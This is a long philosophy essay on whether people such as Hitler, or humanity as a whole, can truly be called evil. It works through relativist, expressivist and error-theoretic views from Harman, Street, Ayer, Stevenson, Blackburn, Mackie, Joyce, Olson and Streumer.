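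To Harman, "Hitler ought not to have done that" sounds weak "not because of the enormity of what Hitler did" but because moral considerations could not have moved him. Lomasky thinks the enormity alone is enough. It would be just as ludicrous to tell a driver calmly that obliterating pedestrians is wrong. Harman's comparison with Stalin can't settle the matter, because Stalin, as Harman describes him, also differs from Hitler in his motives. A better test varies callousness and the size of the crime separately, and it favours Lomasky. If a completely callous man steals a stranger's umbrella, it sounds natural to say that he ought not to have taken it. If a man capable of remorse murders a family, "he ought not to have done that" still sounds too weak.

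Even if Harman is right about language, his third step is a claim about Hitler's psychology that could be false. His 1978 paper makes that claim harder to defend, because he holds there that a moral demand applies to someone who rejects it only because of ignorance of the facts, bad reasoning or some non-moral defect such as irrationality. Hitler's beliefs about Jews were false and wildly irrational. If he would have accepted the ban on murdering Jews had he not held those beliefs, the ban applied to him, and we can properly say that he ought to have obeyed it. Many of his subordinates could probably have been moved by moral considerations. In 1943, Himmler assured SS officers that they had remained decent while carrying out mass murder, an assurance that would have had little point if they did not care about decency.

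*A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* raises a different problem. If the argument about reasons worked, it would show that Harman's Stalin acted wrongly and his Hitler did not, whoever was judging them. That looks like an objective principle that nobody is to blame for ignoring reasons he did not have, and it does not show that moral truth depends on the judge. Harman would say that the judgment about Hitler is out of place, not that Hitler acted rightly, but either way the argument concerns the person judged. Harman therefore needs a separate argument for relativism about judges, and he later relied on the persistence of moral disagreement.

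### Street's Caligula

Sharon Street's constructivism starts from something like Harman's view of reasons. She holds that a person's reasons follow from the values he already holds, together with the non-moral facts. People can be wrong about their reasons. A man who wants to stay alive has a reason to put down a poisoned drink even if he thinks it is harmless. But he is mistaken by the standard of his own values, and unlike Korsgaard, Street doesn't think those values must include other people's humanity. She also argues that if objective values existed, evolution would have led us to them only by an enormous coincidence.

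Street's hardest case comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who imagines a Caligula whose aim is to maximise other people's suffering. This Caligula is ideally coherent. He knows all the facts, reasons without error and has no other values that torture would frustrate. In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Street accepts that he has no reason to stop torturing people.

Her main defence is that we picture an ordinary torturer when the example requires someone very different. Real torturers also want friendship, respect and a tolerable opinion of themselves, and these values nearly always give them a reason to stop. Someone with none of these values would hardly be recognisable as human. If we imagine an intelligent alien instead, it seems less shocking that he might have no reason to spare us. Harman used aliens for much the same purpose.

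This explains well why the conclusion sounds so bad, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is true. A realist can imagine the alien just as clearly and still think that the victims' agony gives the alien a reason to stop. But the realist then has to explain what it means for the alien to have this reason when no amount of information or clear thinking would ever lead him to act on it.

On Street's view, Caligula has no reason to stop, but our values give us excellent reasons to stop him. We can also truly call him cruel, and our values condemn cruelty whatever he thinks of it. He seems to be evil in the narrow sense too, even if he has no more reason than a tiger to behave differently. Unlike a tiger, which doesn't know what it is doing to its prey, he understands suffering perfectly and wants more of it. That would not be enough, however, if an evil person must also have turned away from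 reasons that he himself had.

Hitler was much less coherent than this. He relied on false beliefs, and his war destroyed the country he wanted to make great, so on Street's view he probably had reasons to stop. How many he had depends on whether his beliefs about Jews caused his hatred of them or resulted from it.

### What this means for the rest of us

"Hitler was evil" is true on all these views, at least when most of us say it. The truth of the other claims depends more on whose attitudes count. On the simple theory, "most people are morally bad" is true whenever a sincere misanthrope says it. But Hume says we make allowance for some selfishness when we judge people, because we know it is inseparable from human nature. The ordinary self-interest that Kant called evil would therefore count as vice only if there was an unusual amount of it.

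Another of Hume's arguments, in *Of the Dignity or Meanness of Human Nature*, casts doubt on the claim itself. He observes that we call people wise or virtuous by comparing them with others. If the stupidest person alive were as wise as Cicero, we would still say that wise people were rare, because we would reserve "wise" for those who stood out. So we learn almost nothing about the species from the claim that few people are virtuous. If "bad" likewise means worse than people usually are, most people can't be bad. But "bad" may not be comparative in this way. A doctor can find that most of her patients are ill, and someone with a fixed idea of decency could find that most people fall short of it.

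Hume thinks the only comparison worth making when judging human nature is between our selfish motives and our social ones. He says we should think badly of our nature if the selfish ones were much stronger. He doubts that they are, since most people with families spend more on them than on their own pleasures. Hume doesn't mind if a cynic calls this self-love too, provided the cynic admits that this kind of self-love makes people kind to one another. By this standard, the claim that human beings are evil by nature is false, but it would be true if people were crueler or less affectionate.

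Harman's theory is lenient for another reason. We think it worse to harm people than to fail to help them, so a doctor may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others. Harman explains this as the result of tacit bargaining. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would refuse a strict duty to help, since they would do most of the helping. If he is right, people who give little to distant strangers have probably broken no agreement, and much of the case against most of humanity disappears. Lomasky objects that the rich would have refused even the weak duty of charity we recognise. He also cites Christopher New's point that a strong but poor man has little to gain from a rule against harming the weak and rich. The bargain therefore doesn't explain our morality very well, and we may have duties that the powerful would have rejected.

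These views have the most trouble with the claim that humanity as a whole is morally bad. An agreement among human beings can hardly bind humanity as a single agent, so Harman would have to treat the claim as something other than an inner judgment. Firth's observer is otherwise a normal human being, but he has no stake in the matter and might condemn us. Nothing in Hume's account prevents people from disapproving of their own species. Whether all of humanity could fail a standard that comes from human beings is a separate question.

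A verdict that is true by our lights may be enough to condemn someone, depending on what we want from condemnation. Anna's own values are enough for her to hate what Hitler did, support the trials of his accomplices and teach her children not to be like him. She may need more if she wants to tell a perfectly coherent Caligula that he had reason to act differently. According to Harman and Street, Caligula had such a reason only if it came from something in him.

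Karl can say that Hitler was a great man by his lights. Relativists need not treat this as a draw, though they are often accused of doing so, because there is no neutral judge to declare one. When Anna compares the two verdicts, she uses her own values, by which Karl's is monstrous. Harman's later relativism makes this harder to say. He came to hold that moral claims are true only relative to a moral framework, and that no framework is itself true. *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, an undated seminar note, points out that this conflicts with one popular theory of truth, on which to call a claim true is just to assert it. On that theory, if Anna accepts her framework's claim that mass murder is evil, she must also accept that it is true, so she can't add that nothing in her framework is true. Harman would need a more demanding theory of truth to avoid this.

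With such a theory, Anna could consistently say that Hitler was evil by her standard and that no standard is the true one. Karl could just as consistently say that Hitler was good by Karl's standard. Anna would still have all her own reasons to oppose Hitler, but if she thinks his victims had a claim on him regardless of what he or anyone else valued, she believes something that relativists deny.

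## Expressivism: calling people evil expresses an attitude

Relativists think that when Anna calls Hitler evil, she describes him correctly by her own standard. Expressivists think she is expressing an attitude, which she could also have expressed by hissing at his picture. On their view, she isn't describing anything, not even her standard or her feelings.

Expressing a state of mind is different from reporting it. A man at a lecture can report his boredom by saying "I am bored", or express it by yawning. His report is false if the lecture fascinates him, but a yawn can't be false, even if he fakes it. In the same way, if Anna says "I disapprove of Hitler", she reports an attitude, and her report is false if she admires him. According to expressivists, saying "Hitler was evil" is more like yawning, because it expresses her disapproval rather than reporting it.

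### Ayer and Stevenson

The best-known early version of this view is the emotivism of A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Ayer thought that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or testable by experience, and moral judgments seemed to be neither. He also rejected simple subjectivism, the view that calling an act right means that one approves of it, because a man who admits that he sometimes approves of what is wrong does not contradict himself. Ayer concluded that moral words add nothing to a statement's factual content. "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and "wrongly" expresses disapproval, as a horrified tone of voice would. "Hitler was evil" doesn't mention anything Hitler did, so on this view it seems to state nothing, like his name followed by exclamation marks.

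Emotivism does not imply that Karl is right about Hitler whenever he is sincere, since it holds that there is nothing for him to be right about. But it seems to make disagreement impossible, because two people who state nothing cannot contradict each other. Ayer accepted this, and claimed that people never really dispute about values, only about facts, in the hope that agreeing on the facts will lead them to share an attitude. Anna can show Karl that there was no Jewish conspiracy. If he accepts every fact and still admires Hitler, Ayer thinks she has no arguments left and can only insult him.

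Charles Stevenson gave a better account of disagreement in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). In his example, one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other wants to hear a symphony. They disagree even if neither has a false belief, because they want incompatible things and each is trying to change the other's mind. Stevenson called this disagreement in interest, and later disagreement in attitude. He thought we make moral judgments mainly to influence people, and said his view differs from subjectivism as irrigating a desert differs from describing one.

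This solves the problem that simple subjectivism had with Anna and Karl. They disagree because she condemns Hitler and he admires him, whereas if each were only describing their own psychology, each could accept what the other said. Stevenson also explains why facts matter in moral arguments but don't always settle them. A sympathetic man and a cold one might agree about every effect of giving money to the unemployed and still disagree about whether to do it. The sympathetic man could then describe the lives of the poor so movingly that the other came to care about them. Stevenson calls this persuasion rather than a rational method, but sees no reason to scorn it.

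Stevenson's account needs some repair. Anna and Karl would still disagree if she had given up trying to change him, so conflicting attitudes must be enough for disagreement. Stevenson's cinema example also invites Enoch's objection that friends should compromise over films but not over dogfights. Stevenson says that moral approval is a stronger attitude than liking, and that people feel indignant or shocked when something offends it. This doesn't answer Enoch, whose objection is about what people should do, not how strongly they feel. An expressivist can reply that she disapproves of settling disputes about cruelty by tossing a coin, however little anyone minds the cruelty. This reply answers a question about morality with a moral judgment, as later expressivists do with most objections.

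### Should evil people have power?

In 1965 Geach raised a problem that expressivists have worked on ever since. It affects arguments like this one:

1. If human beings are evil, they should not be trusted with power.
2. Human beings are evil.
3. So they should not be trusted with power.

Anyone who accepts the first two steps has to accept the third. Emotivists say the second step expresses disapproval of human beings. But the first step only states what follows if human beings are evil, so someone who is very fond of human beings can accept it. "Human beings are evil" expresses no disapproval there. If disapproval is all the words mean, their meaning changes between the two steps, and the argument fails just as it would if "bank" meant a river bank in one step and a savings bank in the other.

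Realists avoid this difficulty because they can say that the same claim occurs in both steps and that the speaker asserts it only in the second. Geach credited this point to the logician Gottlob Frege, so philosophers call the difficulty the Frege-Geach problem. It also arises without the word "if". Someone who wonders whether human beings are evil has not yet condemned them, and someone who says they are not evil is doing the opposite of condemning them.

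Hare pointed out that sentences can have something like logical relations without being true or false. For example, "Take an umbrella" follows from "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "It is raining". This helps explain the conclusion of the argument about power, but not its opening "if" clause. We can put a command after "then", but "if take an umbrella" and "if boo to human beings" are ungrammatical.

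Simon Blackburn suggested in 1984 that conditionals express attitudes towards combinations of attitudes. On his account, someone who asserts the first step expresses approval of opposing human power as a result of disapproving of human beings. Someone who is fond of human beings can also have this attitude. But a person who has it, condemns human beings and is still happy to put them in charge has clashing attitudes, which Blackburn calls "a fractured sensibility".

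Critics object that a clash of attitudes is not a contradiction. A man who approves of exercising after every large meal may eat one and then stay on the sofa. He has failed by his own standards, but he hasn't made a logical mistake.

Expressivists also have difficulty explaining the word "not". A pessimist thinks that human beings are evil, an optimist thinks that they are not, and a third person is undecided. Only the pessimist disapproves of human beings, so whether someone disapproves can't distinguish the optimist from the undecided person. The expressivist can say that the optimist tolerates human beings, but then has to explain why tolerance and disapproval are inconsistent.

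Mark Schroeder's *Being For* (2008) offers a solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* explains using the example of murder. Schroeder introduces a single basic attitude, being for something, which is a little like intending it. If we apply this to human beings, the pessimist is for condemning them, the optimist is for not condemning them, and the undecided person is for neither. The pessimist's and optimist's attitudes then conflict in the same way as an intention to go and an intention not to go. This familiar kind of inconsistency doesn't require a special clash between two different attitudes.

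The drawback is that the theory has to cover much more than morality. "Either human beings are evil or historians exaggerate" has a moral half and a factual half, and a single logic for the whole sentence requires both halves to express the same kind of attitude. Schroeder therefore has to treat the belief that grass is green as being for proceeding as if grass is green. This is a strange result for expressivists, who started by contrasting moral judgments with descriptions. Schroeder also expected trouble with tenses and with words such as "most", which is awkward because "Hitler was evil" is in the past tense and "most people are morally bad" begins with "most". Many expressivists think he has shown only that his method is the wrong one, and are prepared to leave some clashes between attitudes unexplained.

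Others give up the idea that moral words express only attitudes. In *Higher-Order Expressivism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) argues that pure expressivists are unlikely to solve the problem but that hybrid theories can, because they take moral judgments to involve both a belief and something like a desire. This seems fairly natural for "evil", which could attribute extreme cruelty to someone and also condemn him for it, much as a slur both describes and insults. The logical relations between claims about evil would then depend mostly on the factual part. But hybrid theorists must specify the factual part. If it is whatever property the speaker disapproves of, Anna and Karl are again attributing different properties to Hitler. If it is the same for everyone, Karl could agree that Hitler had the property and object only to the condemnation.

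Even a complete solution might leave another worry, which Cian Dorr raised in 2002. Suppose a woman believes that if Hitler was evil, he is in hell. She then comes to think that he was evil and concludes that he is in hell. According to expressivists, only her attitude to Hitler changed before she drew this conclusion, so she seems to have reached a belief about where he is by wishful thinking. The natural reply is that people seldom start condemning someone without learning something about him. But she presumably learned about the camps, not about hell, so the expressivist still has to explain how her disapproval can be a response to evidence.

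### "It is true that Hitler was evil"

Ayer accepted that moral judgments are never true. Blackburn wants to keep nearly everything that realists say about morality without accepting their account of what makes it true, and he calls this project quasi-realism. He relies partly on the theory that to call a claim true is just to assert it, which is also a problem for Harman's relativism. On this theory, "It is true that Hitler was evil" means no more than "Hitler was evil". Anna can say both, and she can tell Karl that what he says is false.

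Anna can say that Hitler would still have been evil if everyone had come to admire him, although this case seems harder. When she imagines that world, she disapproves of the Hitler in it as much as of the real one, and her answer expresses the disapproval she feels now, not the admiration she would feel there. If she said that Hitler was evil only because people condemn him, she would be expressing a much odder attitude, a willingness to excuse mass murder wherever it is popular. Blackburn therefore treats the claim that morality doesn't depend on our attitudes as a moral claim, and he accepts it.

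He explains doubt in a similar way. Anna thinks badly of most people, but she may suspect that she is wrong about them. On his account, she suspects that someone with the kind of moral outlook she admires, perhaps better informed or more patient than she is, would judge them differently.

Realists and quasi-realists can both say that it is true, and a fact, that Hitler was evil whatever anyone thinks, so it can be hard to see what they disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes James Dreier's suggestion that they disagree about the order of explanation. A realist explains what it is to think that Hitler was evil by mentioning evil, since the thought represents him as having that property. Similarly, it would be hard to say what a thought about protons is without mentioning protons. An expressivist mentions only an attitude such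 as disapproval, and then explains talk about the property by how people use the word. This disagreement is real, but it is about what moral thinking consists in, and people could have it while agreeing completely about Hitler.

Bex-Priestley rejects Dreier's suggestion and thinks that expressivists are distinctive in holding that moral beliefs are necessarily like desires. If they are right, nobody could sincerely judge that Hitler was evil and be entirely indifferent to it. Most people would doubt that a man meant it if he called Hitler evil but happily displayed his portrait at home. Serial killers who call their own crimes evil are a possible counterexample. They may only mean that other people call such crimes evil, or part of them may disapprove, but some of them seem to mean exactly what they say.

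Quasi-realists can't say, as realists can, that our values might be so badly wrong that no evidence or reflection would ever correct them. For Bex-Priestley, to think we might be wrong is to think we might change our minds if we had more evidence and more coherent beliefs, so he considers it incoherent to suppose that we could never find out the moral truth. He regards this as an advantage because it rules out a radical kind of scepticism, but a realist will reply that it rules out a real possibility.

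### Does expressivism collapse into subjectivism?

The opposite charge is that expressivists are really subjectivists. Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A Problem for Expressivism*, deny that expressivists can explain how a moral sentence expresses an attitude without also reporting it. Applied to Hitler, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We have tacitly agreed to call Hitler evil only when we disapprove of him.
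2. To keep to this agreement, Anna must believe that she disapproves of him when she calls him evil.
3. So her sentence expresses that belief, and is true if the belief is true.

If this is right, "Hitler was evil" again means something like "I disapprove of Hitler", with all the old problems.

The third step does not follow. Anna presumably has to believe that she believes grass is green in order to say so sincerely, but whether her sentence is true depends on the color of the grass. Michael Ridge gives this reply, and Suikkanen finds it plausible in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, along with a reply from Dreier. Dreier points out that a person can properly say "Open the door!" only if she is in a position to give orders, but she isn't reporting that she is. And if moral sentences did report attitudes, "Abortion is wrong, so I have at least one moral attitude" would be a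 valid argument, which it is not.

Suikkanen then argues that Anna must agree that Hitler was evil if and only if she can now correctly say so. He takes expressivists to hold that people use a moral sentence correctly whenever they use it sincerely, and Anna is sincere if she disapproves of Hitler. She therefore has to accept that Hitler was evil if and only if she disapproves of him. Whether he was evil would then depend on her disapproval, even though she would not be talking about herself.

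An expressivist should deny that sincerity is enough to make a moral claim correct. Karl admires Hitler, so he uses "Hitler was a great man" properly, just as a man who believes that the Earth is flat uses "the Earth is flat" properly. Both may still be wrong. Suikkanen answers that the shape of the Earth makes the second man wrong, whereas expressivists can offer only their own attitudes, which explain why they think Karl is wrong but don't make him wrong. But if someone asks Anna what makes Karl wrong, she will mention Treblinka, not her feelings. A critic may want an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values, but expressivists think there is none. The lack of such an answer may be a good reason to be a realist, but it doesn't show that expressivists are subjectivists.

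### Condemning everyone, including oneself

"Humanity as a whole is morally bad" expresses disapproval of a group that includes the speaker. This is coherent, since people are often ashamed of their own families and countries. It is less clear whether the disapproval is a form of blame. Allan Gibbard, another leading expressivist, holds roughly that people are to blame for something if it makes sense for them to feel guilty about it and for others to resent them. If all of humanity is to blame, there is no one else to resent it. Individuals can resent one another, but no single motorist deserves much resentment for a city's deadly smoke. The collective verdict may therefore express something more like shame or dismay than blame.

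In Hare's version of expressivism, moral judgments are prescriptions that apply to everyone in relevantly similar circumstances, including the speaker. A misanthrope who condemns people for their greed is therefore also telling himself not to be greedy. If he could easily be more generous but makes no effort, Hare would doubt his sincerity. The misanthrope can exempt himself only by finding a relevant difference between himself and everyone else. "Human beings are evil by nature" is harder to treat as a prescription. Rudolf Carnap, an earlier and cruder prescriptivist, thought that "Killing is evil" means "Do not kill", but the same translation would turn this claim into an instruction not to be human, which nobody can obey.

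Expressivism doesn't settle whether any of these verdicts is warranted. The pessimist and the optimist can agree about every massacre and act of kindness in history and still disagree about humanity, as Stevenson's two men did about the unemployed. Each can give reasons and call the other mistaken, but an expressivist who says which of them is right is also expressing an attitude.

However, expressivism makes one kind of misanthropy very hard to defend. Someone who condemns most of what people do, and many of their moral feelings, can rely on the moral feelings she still trusts. But if she thinks all human moral feelings are corrupt, she can't approve of the feelings that lead her to condemn them. Augustine could say that God's judgment remained sound when ours did not, but an expressivist can rely only on human attitudes to condemn humanity.

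## Error theory: no one is good or evil

Error theorists agree with realists that Anna is trying to state a fact when she calls Hitler evil. They think she fails, because nobody has the property she attributes to him. They think the same about claims that people are good. Similarly, atheists think that someone who says "God loves you" is trying to state a fact but fails, because there is no God.

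The best-known argument for the theory comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). On the usual reading it runs as follows:

1. Moral claims purport to describe values or requirements that bind people objectively, whatever they want and whatever rules they accept.
2. There are no such values or requirements.
3. So nobody is good or evil, and no act is right or wrong.

The first premise is about what people mean, and the second is about what the world contains. Realists usually accept the first and deny the second. Subjectivists do the reverse, so error theorists have to defend both premises.

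### The argument from queerness

Mackie's main reason for the second premise is his argument from queerness, by which he meant strangeness. The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of instruction. Someone who tells you "Go to bed now" usually assumes that you want a good night's sleep, and should withdraw the instruction if you want nothing that going to bed would bring you. But nobody withdraws "Don't murder children" on learning that the murderer enjoys it. Philosophers call instructions that apply whatever a person wants categorical imperatives.

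The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* explains that Mackie objected only to categorical imperatives that hold independently of every institution and are just there "in the nature of things". He did not object to those that depend on an institution. For example, a chess player has to move her bishop diagonally even when she would much rather not, but that requirement exists only because people play chess, and nobody is logically committed to playing. Mackie thought the same of promising, another human institution.

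He illustrated such requirements with two examples. In Plato's philosophy, understanding that something is good is enough to move a person to pursue it. Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century theologian, thought that certain situations require certain actions by their nature. If such requirements existed, the scene at the well in Mencius's example would include a demand that somebody grab the child.

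Realists can easily give up Plato's version. People often seem to know that something is wrong and not care, so moral facts need not have the power to move everyone who recognises them. Clarke's version is harder to give up. If the child's danger gives an onlooker no reason to help when he doesn't care about children, it is unclear in what sense he is required to help.

The argument also has an epistemic form. The onlooker can see where the child is, and he knows from experience what will happen if she falls, but he doesn't seem to learn of a demand in either way. Mackie concluded that we would need a faculty for detecting moral facts unlike any we use to learn about the rest of the world. This adds little to the metaphysical form, because we need a strange faculty only if moral facts are strange. If Hitler's depravity consisted in his hatreds and beliefs, as Sturgeon holds, historians can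 discover it in the usual ways. Mackie could reply that depravity of this kind has no authority, since a man could admit to it and ask why it should bother him.

Strangeness is weak evidence that something doesn't exist. Consciousness is also unlike anything else we know of, and hardly anyone concludes that nobody is conscious. Later error theorists have therefore tried to explain more exactly what is wrong with moral facts.

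### Joyce, Olson and Streumer

Richard Joyce's *The Myth of Morality* (2001) relies on a theory of reasons. If Hitler was morally required to stop, he must have had a reason to stop, whatever he wanted. But Joyce thinks the most defensible theory is that people's reasons for acting ultimately depend on their own ends. He concludes that nobody is ever morally required to do anything. His argument improves on Mackie's because many philosophers accept that theory of reasons without finding anything spooky about morality.

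Harman accepted a similar theory, but he held that "evil", unlike "ought", doesn't imply that the person had a reason to act differently. If he was right about the word, Joyce's argument shows that Hitler violated no requirement but doesn't refute "Hitler was evil". An error theorist can answer that calling someone evil implies that other people have reason to oppose him, whether or not they want to. Most people seem to use the word that way, and Joyce rejects reasons of that kind.

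Jonas Olson's *Moral Error Theory* (2014) stays closer to Mackie. Sampson's *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory* sets out the argument in steps. Moral facts entail that some facts favour certain actions. For example, the child's danger favours grabbing her. This favouring is irreducibly normative, meaning that it does not consist in anyone's desires or in the rules of any institution. Olson thinks this relation is so strange that we should not believe in it. He admits that he can't argue for this further, and calls it "metaphysical bedrock". He therefore gives someone like Enoch no reason to change his mind, since Enoch thinks we cannot deliberate without assuming that some facts favour some actions.

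Bart Streumer's *Unbelievable Errors* (2017) does not depend on finding anything strange. His argument is about all normative properties, including being a reason for belief. Applied to evil, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Two people who are exactly alike in every descriptive respect cannot differ in whether they are evil.
2. So "evil" necessarily applies to the same people as some descriptive phrase, even if the phrase is an endless list of all the ways of being evil.
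3. Two phrases that necessarily apply to the same things ascribe the same property.
4. So if there is such a property as being evil, it is a descriptive property.
5. But it is not a descriptive property, because nobody could ever say which one it is.
6. So there is no such property.

Most philosophers accept the first step, which is the principle of supervenience that Sturgeon used. The third is much more doubtful. Necessarily, a figure has three angles if and only if it has three sides, but having three angles still seems different from having three sides. Streumer replies to this and many other counterexamples, but his criterion remains controversial. The fifth step is also questionable. If evil is an enormously complicated descriptive property, we may be unable to say which one only because our minds are limited.

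### No comfort for the misanthrope

If the error theory is true, all four claims about human beings are untrue, and so are the corresponding positive claims that human beings are good by nature, that most people are morally decent, and that humanity is on the whole a fine thing. Mencius and Xunzi were then both mistaken if they meant to attribute objective goodness or badness to people. If Xunzi meant only that people produce disorder when they follow their inborn desires, he made a factual claim, and the theory doesn't count against it.

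Misanthropes sometimes sound like error theorists when they dismiss morality as a sham, but then they complain that people are greedy hypocrites. Mackie remarks, in a passage reproduced in LibreTexts' *JL Mackie*, that a man who calls all talk of morality "tripe" is probably making moral judgments of his own. A consistent error theorist has to give up moral complaints about people too. According to Pigden (2007), in *Nihilism, Nietzsche and the Doppelganger Problem*, Nietzsche was an error theorist even about the elitist morality he himself subscribed to.

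Error theory doesn't support optimists either. An error theorist who denies that Hitler was evil is not saying anything in his favour. She can still hate him as much as Anna does and want to stop anyone like him.

### If Hitler was not evil, what was he?

Even so, "Hitler was not evil" sounds like a defence of Hitler, and it causes a logical problem that Charles Pigden named the Doppelganger Problem:

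1. According to the error theory, "Hitler was evil" is false.
2. If a claim is false, its negation is true, so "Hitler was not evil" is true.
3. "Hitler was not evil" is also a moral claim.
4. So some moral claims are true, and the error theory is false.

Pigden solves this problem by restricting the theory to non-negative judgments, as summarised in Atheist Ethicist's *The Absence of Moral Properties* (2016). On this version, "Hitler was evil" and "Hitler was good" are false, while "Hitler was not evil" and "Hitler was not good" are true. This seems reasonable, since someone who doesn't believe in unicorns can truthfully say "My dog is not a unicorn", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral anti-realism notes.

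"Hitler was not evil" still sounds outrageous because of what people usually imply by saying it. If a historian said it in a lecture, her audience would assume she thought he was misunderstood, or at worst merely bad. She could cancel this implication by adding that he wasn't good, mediocre or misunderstood either, because no one has any moral qualities. Her audience might think this mad, but they would no longer think she was defending him.

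The problem is worse for permissibility. Every action seems to be either permissible or impermissible, and standard logical systems for words such as "ought" build this in. If genocide is not impermissible, then it must be permissible, which sounds like a repulsive moral claim. The error theorist would also have to call that claim false, and so contradict herself.

Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, reply with an analogy. Some communities used to classify objects as spiritually pure or impure. Suppose they thought that everything had to be one or the other. We don't believe in spiritual impurity, so we deny that a certain house is impure, but it would be absurd to conclude that we must think it pure. The rule that everything is pure or impure assumes that spiritual purity exists, though it may look like a rule of logic to people who believe in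 purity. Streumer and Wodak think the rule about permissibility makes the same kind of assumption. They add that the number 157 is not permissible, and nobody would conclude that it is impermissible.

Critics have replied that error theorists still owe a proper account of the logic of moral words, despite this analogy. Streumer and Wodak (2023) defend the analogy again in *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?*. Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, tries to keep the rule by distinguishing two senses of "permissible". Killing in self-defence is strongly permissible, because something justifies an act that would otherwise be forbidden. Pouring yourself some coffee is weakly permissible, because there is no reason against it. An error theorist can then accept that every act is either strongly impermissible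 or weakly permissible, and place every act in the second group. The theorist must then say that genocide is permissible in the same sense as pouring coffee. Hamer can fairly reply that this only repeats the denial that anything forbids genocide, but the example shows how much that denial involves.

Another answer is that neither sentence about Hitler is true. W. F. Kalf thinks that moral claims presuppose moral properties, much as "The present king of France is bald" presupposes a king. If the presupposition is false, neither the claim nor its negation is true. Streumer and Wodak object that Hitler, unlike the present king of France, existed. Sentences about him are more like "Barack Obama has supernatural powers", which seems false, while its negation seems true.

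Error theory is easier to apply to "good" and "evil" than to "permissible" and "impermissible", because most people already accept that someone can be neither good nor evil. Kant, however, argued that every human being must be one or the other. An error theorist would say he made the same mistake as the people who sorted houses into pure and impure.

### Sheepdogs and human rights

Mackie allowed that some evaluations are true. If the judges at a sheepdog trial award points for bringing the sheep in quickly and calmly, one dog can really be better than another. The same goes for grading apples. These evaluations are relative to standards that people have agreed on or assumed, and a dog can meet such a standard whether or not anybody notices.

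So it can also be true that Hitler was evil by the standard of human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) prohibits slavery, torture and arbitrary imprisonment, and Hitler's government practised all of them on a vast scale. If we agree to call someone evil when he is responsible for enough of this, Hitler clearly meets the standard.

But this verdict is weaker than the one Anna had in mind. Karl, her Nazi opponent, could accept it without embarrassment, just as a cat owner can accept that her cat would do badly at a sheepdog trial. He doesn't care about human rights, and on Mackie's view there is no further fact that he ought to. Supporters of human rights can still point out that their standard helps people who want to live without fear of the police. That argument appeals to what somebody wants, as does a farmer's criticism of a sheepdog trial that gives points for barking.

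The same standard is less useful for the other claims. Most people have never tortured or enslaved anyone, so the claim that most people are bad is probably false by a standard of grave violations. The declaration also has no test for what people are like from birth. Someone who wants to condemn human nature needs a different standard and has to explain why anyone should adopt it.

Mackie may have thought that all morality is of this relative kind. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, counts forty-six places where Mackie gives his thesis as the denial of objective values, and none where he denies that there are moral values. Mackie also called himself a subjectivist and defended moral principles in the second half of his book. On Berker's reading, the only error Mackie found was the assumption of objectivity that people build into their moral judgments, so he could have accepted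 that Hitler was evil by standards we have made. Berker admits it is awkward for his reading that Mackie also called his view "moral skepticism", a puzzling name for subjectivism. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, takes Mackie to be an error theorist who wanted to reform our moral concepts.

Whatever Mackie thought, the first premise of the standard argument faces a serious objection. Stephen Finlay agrees that nothing has absolute authority over everyone, but in *The Error in the Error Theory* he denies that moral claims need such authority to be true. He argues that even if speakers assume their standards have it, this assumption is not part of what they mean. Similarly, people who believed that the Sun went round the Earth could still say truly that the Sun had set.

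If no one is objectively good or evil, whether anyone is good or evil at all depends on how central objectivity is to those concepts, which is hard to settle. Physicists still believed in atoms after splitting them, although the word comes from the Greek for "indivisible", whereas people who stopped believing in magic also stopped believing in witches. David Lewis thought that, strictly speaking, Mackie was right that there are no values, but that we can speak loosely and call something a value even if it doesn't fully deserve the name. He considered the choice mainly a matter of temperament. If so, there may be no fact about whether the error theorist or the subjectivist is right, and studies of what ordinary speakers mean might not settle the question.

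### Surer of Hitler than of the argument

Many people will find it much more obvious that Hitler was evil than that Mackie's premises are true. Philosophers have turned this reaction into an argument modelled on G. E. Moore's answer to sceptics who offered proofs that we cannot know there is an external world. Moore held up his hands and said that here was one hand and here was another. Zeno argued that nothing moves, because anything that moved would have to complete infinitely many tasks. We are right to reject his argument because cars move, even though most of us can't say exactly what is wrong with it.

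Sampson's example of a moral truth is that it is wrong, at least other things being equal, to burn someone alive for the light to read by. If that is true, there is at least one moral truth, and the error theory is false. This seems to beg the question, since only someone who already rejects the theory would accept the example. Sampson replies that he is inviting us to compare two sets of premises and give up the less plausible one. Nearly everybody accepts that the burning is wrong, while even the philosophers who best understand the abstract claims about irreducible favouring or the identity of properties disagree about them.

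In *Paradigmatic Immorality*, Leiber (1975) observes that if it isn't true to call Hitler a bad man, it seems never to be true of anyone. An error theorist can accept this and conclude that nobody is bad. Even if people learn what "bad man" means from examples like Hitler, it doesn't follow that he was bad. The women whom seventeenth-century courts convicted of witchcraft were standard examples of witches, though none of them was a witch.

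Error theorists also try to explain why moral claims would seem obvious even if they were false. Olson suggests that natural selection favoured people who returned favours, kept agreements and punished offenders, and that moral beliefs helped to enforce this behaviour. He adds that most people find the sight of suffering distressing. Sampson replies that the success of such explanations depends on whether realists may assume some moral truths when explaining how we came to know others, and that philosophers have reached a stalemate on this. He infers that Olson has not done enough to outweigh the moral claim's greater initial plausibility. But a stalemate over whether our confidence in moral claims is well founded seems a poor reason to remain as confident as before.

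In *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, McPherson (2009) traces the force of Moore's own arguments to indirect evidence, which he thinks gives less support to moral arguments modelled on them. This might be because denying that cars move would leave us unable to explain how we catch buses and avoid traffic, whereas we could deny that Hitler was evil without giving up anything else we know about him.

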